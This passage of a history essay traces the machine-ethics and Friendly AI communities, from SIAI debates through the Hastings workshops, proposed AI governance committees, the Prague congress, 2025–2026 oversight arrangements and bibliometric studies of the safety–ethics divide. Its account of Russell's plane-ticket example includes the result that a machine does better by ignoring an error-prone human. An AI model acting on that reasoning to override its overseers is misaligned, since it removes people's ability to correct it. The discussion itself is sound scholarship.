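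Yudkowsky also distrusted legislators' competence. In another message, which Hibbard (2003) quotes, he wrote that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows" and that this made it dangerous. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky's newer theory still discounted politics before the singularity.

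The alternative to public control was for a careful team to build a safe AI before anybody built an unsafe one. Bailey endorsed this after the 2007 Summit, where James Hughes, IEET's executive director, had suggested that perhaps only governments should own dangerous AIs, as they do nuclear weapons. Bailey replied that governments are dangerous too and that nobody could permanently prevent people from building AIs in secret, so everyone should support SIAI and hope it succeeded. Bostrom gave a more careful argument for moving quickly. He thought a superintelligence could help people avoid other catastrophes, especially those advanced nanotechnology might cause, so the safest course was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

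This conflicts with Wallach's wish to modulate the speed of technology. To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, superintelligence has a 20% chance, and a safe superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology.

- If superintelligence comes first, the risk is 20%.
- If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.
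- If it comes first and researchers use the extra time to halve the risk from superintelligence to 10%: 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

With these figures, delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from superintelligence to below about 11%. Bostrom did not discuss how much the extra time might reduce that risk. A machine ethicist who thought researchers would learn from each generation of machines would expect a large reduction, while someone who thought there would be a sudden jump would expect a small one.

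There are good reasons to doubt that any of this separated the two groups before 2010. The machine ethicists asked very little of regulators in those years, and the symposium they organised turned down Hibbard, who asked for far more. Wallach's proposals for a committee came after the groups had already been apart for a decade. Some Friendly AI writers were also interested in nearer problems. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* begins with issues that AI might raise in the near future, then turns to machines of human intelligence.

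The machine ethicists asked who would answer for a robot's mistakes, and the same question applies to the careful team in the Friendly AI plan. Bostrom had warned in 2003 that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves. In the 2011 LessWrong thread, a commenter who had donated to SIAI three times wondered why nobody seemed worried about this. The commenter argued that supporters who really believed SIAI was working on the most dangerous problem in the world should "demand oversight" and ask how it spent their money. Another commenter suggested that people with evil intentions are rare, that Yudkowsky did not run SIAI, and that the institute had not been very willing to answer such requests in the past.

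Hibbard continued to think that the politics was the harder part. In the later *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he and Muehlhauser discussed whether machines could learn human values. Hibbard expected that they could. He was more afraid of an AI that understood the values of its rich and powerful owners perfectly and helped them dominate everyone else.

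## The coordinating committee and the two communities after 2014

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, invited leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss whether very advanced AI could be safe. Earlier, almost no one outside the Friendly AI community had worried about this. *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, a 2018 draft report by Wallach, describes how quickly mainstream opinion changed. In 2009 Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired a panel of AI researchers who were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. In Puerto Rico, Selman said that breakthroughs in computer perception and learning had led a majority of AI researchers to have some concern about superintelligence.

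Wallach and James Moor were the only people there who had been active in machine ethics, and Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that the two of them were "backbenchers". He first heard the term "value alignment" there, which meant making an AI system's goals match what people want or value. He found that most of the researchers who used the term knew little or nothing of machine ethics. He also noticed that few guests studied engineering ethics or why complicated systems fail.

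Luke Muehlhauser and others at SIAI had read and criticised some of the machine ethicists' papers, but most of the computer scientists who took up the safety of advanced AI around 2015 had never come across those papers.

### The Hastings Center workshops

In Puerto Rico, Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on AI safety. Wallach, Selman and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied for a grant to bring the different fields together, and Gary Marchant joined them as a fourth co-chair. The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, held three two-day workshops with 20 to 25 people at each. Wallach writes in his introduction to the report that they began in the autumn of 2015, but Russell dates the first workshop to April 2016. The last was in spring 2018.

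The list of 50 participants includes several people from opposite sides of the earlier arguments. Colin Allen, Selmer Bringsjord and Ronald Arkin had worked on giving machines some ethics, and Deborah Johnson had warned against calling such machines moral agents. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly SIAI). Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman also took part. The Andersons and Moor are not on the list.

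According to Wallach, the AI researchers were open to the ethicists but doubted that they had much to offer, and the machine ethicists thought the researchers somewhat naive. At one workshop, Russell asked whether people should begin work on the safety of superintelligence even if it had only a 10% chance of arriving within fifty years. Everyone then agreed to take the possibility seriously, but they did not settle how much money it deserved or whether making today's machines safer would help.

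The final recommendations were:

- Governments, companies, research laboratories and international bodies should hold an International Congress for the Governance of AI by November 2019. It would begin the creation of an international mechanism to monitor AI and find gaps in its oversight. As in Marchant and Wallach's plan for a committee, hard law would come last, although some laws were necessary to deter dangerous practices and protect rights.
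- Universities should train people who understand AI, social science and ethics. Foundations and governments should pay for centres that try to make computers sensitive to human values, by as many different methods as possible.
- Funders should pay for thorough studies of AI in particular sectors, starting with health care.

These recommendations contain little about responsibility. The participants had agreed to set aside "explicitly legal concerns", autonomous weapons and unemployment because they thought other groups were giving these subjects more serious attention.

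Wallach and Marchant partly made up for this in a paper they included in the report. They wanted companies to set up technology review boards to consider worst cases, determine who might be responsible if a system failed, and monitor the system after its release. An AI ethics officer would have the power to take the board's concerns to the company's directors, because managers easily lose or ignore reports. Wallach and Marchant pointed out that few companies can afford to test a system for every setting, so they release it and wait for complaints. In effect, this makes customers research subjects without their consent. Systems that learn add to the problem, since each new thing they learn may be a reason to test them again.

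A review board might well have asked why a medication robot had no limit on how long it could learn to wait. But the board's members would work for the company that sold the robot, and the proposal gave nobody outside the company a right to see the board's conclusions.

### Preferences and reasons

Russell thought AI researchers had made a mistake at the beginning by counting a machine as intelligent if it achieved its objectives. They then had to supply the objectives themselves and, like King Midas, would fail to ask for what they really wanted. In his essay for Wallach's report, Russell described an alternative called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human acts more or less according to their preferences. The machine's only aim is to satisfy those preferences, but it doesn't know for certain what they are and has to learn about them from what the human does.

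This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept oversight. Suppose a digital assistant is considering a non-refundable plane ticket for its owner. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants the ticket, which would then be worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that she doesn't, in which case buying it would be worth −10. With these invented numbers:

- buying at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
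- doing nothing is worth 0
- asking her first, and buying only if she agrees, is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7

Asking is best because she will prevent a purchase she would regret. The machine should let her switch it off for the same reason. An assistant that was already certain of her wishes would gain nothing by asking.

The quality of her answers also matters. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e. This falls below 4 when e is greater than 0.3, so if she is wrong more often than the machine would be, the machine does better by ignoring her. Moor reached a similar conclusion in 1979, when he imagined passengers who took over from a computer driver and crashed. Russell claimed that people would benefit only "under certain assumptions".

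Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology then at Santa Clara University, set out the machine ethicists' doubts in the same report. People often behave badly, so a machine that learns from their behaviour needs carefully chosen examples. Past preferences are also an unreliable guide to what someone ought to do. Her deepest objection was that the machine would learn the pattern of good behaviour without the reasons for it. It could not explain its intentions, take responsibility for the outcome, negotiate when values conflict or learn from a moral mistake.

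Vallor did not think programming in moral rules would solve the problem either. A rule against lying, for instance, has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and no general principle ranks conflicting duties.

Russell disagreed about the moral importance of reasons. He imagined Alice and Bob each giving a dollar to a homeless woman, Alice by reflex and Bob after careful thought. Bob may deserve more credit, but Russell argued that if both were machines without any experience, and the consequences were the same, the difference between their computations would not matter morally.

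This seems right about credit, but an overseer has another reason to care how a robot reaches its decisions. Two robots can behave identically in every test and then differ in a situation the tests didn't cover. Knowing how each one reached its decisions would give the overseer some evidence about which to trust.

Wallach and Vallor then wrote a chapter together, *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue*, which appeared in 2020 in a collection on the ethics of AI. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that they argued analytical approaches alone will not produce machines that people can trust. Vallor's essay sketches the alternative, which comes from Aristotle. A learner begins by following simple rules and imitating good people, and gradually acquires the practical wisdom to judge new cases.

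Vallor called this prospect purely hypothetical. It might require artificial emotions, and attempting it might be wrong if the result could suffer. It therefore doesn't help a hospital buying a robot today, except as a reason to restrict what the robot may do. Vallor wanted both groups to jointly warn governments and companies against automating safety-critical systems too early. The Andersons had wanted this kind of limit in disputed areas of ethics.

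### What became of the committee

In the meantime, Wallach kept promoting the Governance Coordinating Committee (GCC) that he and Marchant had proposed. AAAS's *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, the abstract of a talk he prepared for the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2016, lists three recommendations:

- Spend 10% of the funding for AI and robotics research on studying, managing and adapting to the effects of intelligent machines on society.
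- Create a coordinating committee for AI and robotics, with a mandate to favour soft law over statutes and regulatory agencies.
- Have the US president declare that lethal autonomous weapons violate existing humanitarian law, which Wallach had been urging since 2012.

The first is the only one with a number, so it would be the easiest to check. A funder with a budget of $200 million would have to set aside $20 million for work on social effects.

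Wallach and Marchant had first designed the GCC for the United States. In spring 2016, Wallach began a project with Anja Kaspersen, a diplomat who later directed disarmament affairs at the UN in Geneva, to build an international version. In their 2018 paper, Wallach and Marchant proposed a global committee with national or regional ones alongside it. The global committee would collect good practices that poorer countries could adopt without writing their own rules. It would avoid usurping the authority of bodies such as the IEEE, a professional society that sets engineering standards, because organisations that fear losing authority won't take part.

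In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a European agency for robotics and AI. Wallach and Marchant saw some of the GCC's functions in this plan. They thought its stronger emphasis on regulation might suit Europe but doubted it would suit many other countries.

By 2018 no country had created a GCC, though people had discussed and praised the idea at the UN in Geneva and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Wallach and Marchant wrote that the idea was making people think creatively about governance, and that this mattered more than whether anyone ever built one. This is too generous to their audiences, because the purpose of the GCC was to give somebody the job of noticing gaps, and discussing the idea doesn't do that.

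### The Prague congress

The International Congress was their best chance of turning the praise they had received into an institution. At the third Hastings workshop, Wallach suggested holding it in 2020 or 2021. The others thought this was too late and asked for it within a year if possible. In September 2018, 70 people from companies, international organisations and research groups met in New York during the UN General Assembly and endorsed a congress for November 2019.

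The organisers then chose the National Museum in Prague as the venue and moved the date to 16–18 April 2020. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that small groups of experts would first identify the most promising mechanisms, and that the congress would then vote on whether there was overwhelming support for any of them. He wanted a large delegation from China and people from poorer countries that AI would affect. GoodAI, a Czech AI company that helped to organise the congress, described one of the preparatory meetings in its *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020). The meeting was held in Brussels that February, and Wallach joined by video link.

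The pandemic stopped it two months later. World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)*, an account by one of the two convening organisations, says that they postponed the meeting to May 2021 and then replaced it with two online events that spring. Digital Watch's *The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI)* dates them to March and 13 April. The congress's website, ICGAI, now describes the initiative in the past tense.

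There is no sign that the online audience ever held the vote, or that the events led to a new body. The pandemic is enough to explain the cancellation, but it explains less well why nobody revived the congress afterwards, since its listed partners included the City of Prague, the IEEE, the accountancy firm PwC and several universities. No national government was among the partners, and a vote by the participants would not have been binding.

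### From a committee to an observatory

The UN took up part of the idea. Wallach advised the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which in 2019 proposed what he called a "network of networks", very similar to a GCC. According to Wallach, the panel combined his research with other people's. Amandeep Singh Gill, who helped run the panel's secretariat, had taken part in the Hastings workshops. The panel offered the network as one of three possible designs for cooperation on digital technology in general, which fell far short of founding a committee for AI.

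Wallach and Kaspersen later directed a programme on AI and equality at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York institute that had co-convened the Prague congress. They held workshops in Paris and Geneva in June 2023 with the IEEE's standards association. The next month, in the Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), they and their partners called for the immediate creation of a global AI observatory. It would have identified and spread good practices, standards and tools, which is much of what a GCC would have done.

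The Carnegie Council (2023) published more details of the design the following day. The observatory would have formal links with the IEEE and UN agencies. Member organisations would nominate its contributors, as they do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to get a wide range of expertise and limit conflicts of interest. This answers one of the questions that Marchant and Wallach left open in 2013, namely who the members should be.

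The same article says that "the age of self-governance is now over". In 2013 Marchant and Wallach wanted their committee to avoid regulation where possible. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, complain that governments are too slow to create binding international rules with an authority to enforce them. They recommend soft law as a lever until those rules exist. So Wallach's preference for soft law had weakened greatly by then, and he was treating it largely as a substitute for laws that did not exist.

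In September 2023 he and Kaspersen sent the framework to Gill, by then the UN's technology envoy, in Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). The following week the Carnegie Council (2023) suggested interim bodies that could start work before states reached a formal agreement. *Complexity and Global AI Governance*, published by the Washington think tank New America, includes the framework among several "thoughtful, robust proposals". The IEEE's standards association had helped to write the framework. As with the GCC, funding was harder to obtain than praise.

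### What exists in late 2026

Three arrangements now do some of the work Marchant and Wallach wanted done. The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and each year summarise the evidence on AI's benefits, risks and effects, without recommending policy. Governments and other groups discuss policy at a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles the Carnegie Council's observatory, but many people had proposed a body modelled on the IPCC, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Wallach influenced it.

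The European Union has gone furthest beyond soft law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

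The Act also gives soft law some force. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice and rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse to sign must still comply and show it in some other way. This deals with the weakness in soft law that Wallach and Marchant had tried to solve with insurers and large buyers.

In the United States, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. This arrangement is closer to Wallach and Marchant's review boards than to their GCC. The outside auditor improves on their plan by bringing in somebody who doesn't work for the company. If a company broke its public promise, the Federal Trade Commission could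 perhaps treat this as deceiving consumers, as Wallach and Marchant suggested in 2018, but nobody has tested that with the accord.

| Arrangement | Does it monitor? | Does it coordinate? | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC, as designed | Yes, including gaps in oversight | Yes, this was its main purpose | No |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, by reviewing evidence | No, the separate Global Dialogue is for that | No |
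| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Yes, with access to documents and models | Partly, through a board of member states | Yes, within the European market |
| White House accord | Yes, through company controls and auditors | Only by giving six companies similar commitments | No |

The GCC's main job, looking across all the organisations for problems that nobody covers, is still largely undone. The home-care robot whose suppliers had all passed the risk to the family illustrates this gap. The UN panel would not review rental contracts. The Commission's new powers would apply only if the robot's software contained a general-purpose model, and then only to the model's maker, not the rental agency. The accord would matter only if one of the six companies had supplied the model. Other laws might help, such as the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply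 to products sold from December 2026. But a family would have to learn this from a lawyer after the fall, which is how Marchant and Wallach had expected such gaps to come to light.

Marchant and Wallach recommended AI for a trial in 2015 because it had few rules, but it now has many. That is arguably a better reason to want a coordinator, though a new one would have to win the cooperation of bodies that already have staff, budgets and, in the Commission's case, the power to impose fines.

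### Ethics and safety researchers today

Wallach thought the Hastings workshops had opened up discussion between disciplines. One of his best examples is Francesca Rossi of IBM, who attended all three. She proposed and helped organise a conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES), which first met in New Orleans in 2018 with 62 papers. Wallach was assessing his own work, because he had organised the workshops, but he admitted that nobody could measure their influence.

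He told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that the two technical projects were converging. Researchers trying to put value alignment into practice had to work with the limited machines that existed, so they were running into the basic problems machine ethicists had described. But he also said that very little had been built on either side.

People now discuss a division between AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety took over much of the Friendly AI community's agenda. AI ethics is mostly about fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use, so it is not simply machine ethics under a new name. The argument about priorities is familiar, however. Some ethicists say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, while some safety researchers find the ethicists' recommendations too vague for an engineer to use.

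Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two sides write together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 (9.5%) matched both.

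They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had been co-authors. Of the links, 83.1% joined people in the same category. The links between categories depended on very few people and papers, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of these links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of links within a category rose to 89.7%.

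The 83.1% figure needs careful interpretation. By the keyword count, 2,328 authors in the network (51%) were neither purely safety nor purely ethics researchers, so many people have written something that touches on both subjects, even if pure safety specialists rarely work with pure ethics specialists. A keyword is also weak evidence of interest, because a safety paper can mention fairness once without discussing it. The study shows that the specialists form distinct groups, but Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" is probably too strong for the field as a whole.

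Co-authorship is also a demanding test, since people can learn a lot from the work of strangers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines how papers in each field engage with the other. It uses four categories, which *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh: confronting the other field, ignoring it, coexisting with it in separate compartments, and critically building bridges to it. It found that 95.4% of the papers ignored the other field and only 163 did not, which implies a sample of about 3,500.

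Those few papers differed by field. Safety papers were more likely than ethics papers to build bridges (2.14% against 1.19%) and to coexist (2.71% against 1.36%). Among papers that referred to the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers confronted safety directly, while 0.9% of the safety papers confronted ethics. This fits the history in one respect, since the workshops had also shown that AI researchers were open to ethicists but not convinced they needed them.

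The 95.4% figure may be less bad than it sounds, because a paper on how to stop a chatbot from revealing dangerous chemistry has no particular need to discuss bias in lending. To know whether the figure is unusual, one would have to compare it with a similar one, such as how often papers on computer vision engage with papers on translation.

Publishing in different places doesn't fully explain the lack of contact. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213. Only 63 of the confirmed safety papers appeared at specialist ethics conferences, but 836 of the 2025 ethics papers, or 69%, appeared at the same mainstream conferences as most of the safety papers. Machine ethicists and SIAI's researchers usually had to go to each other's meetings to meet, while their successors often attend the same conferences but still mostly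 write without reference to each other.
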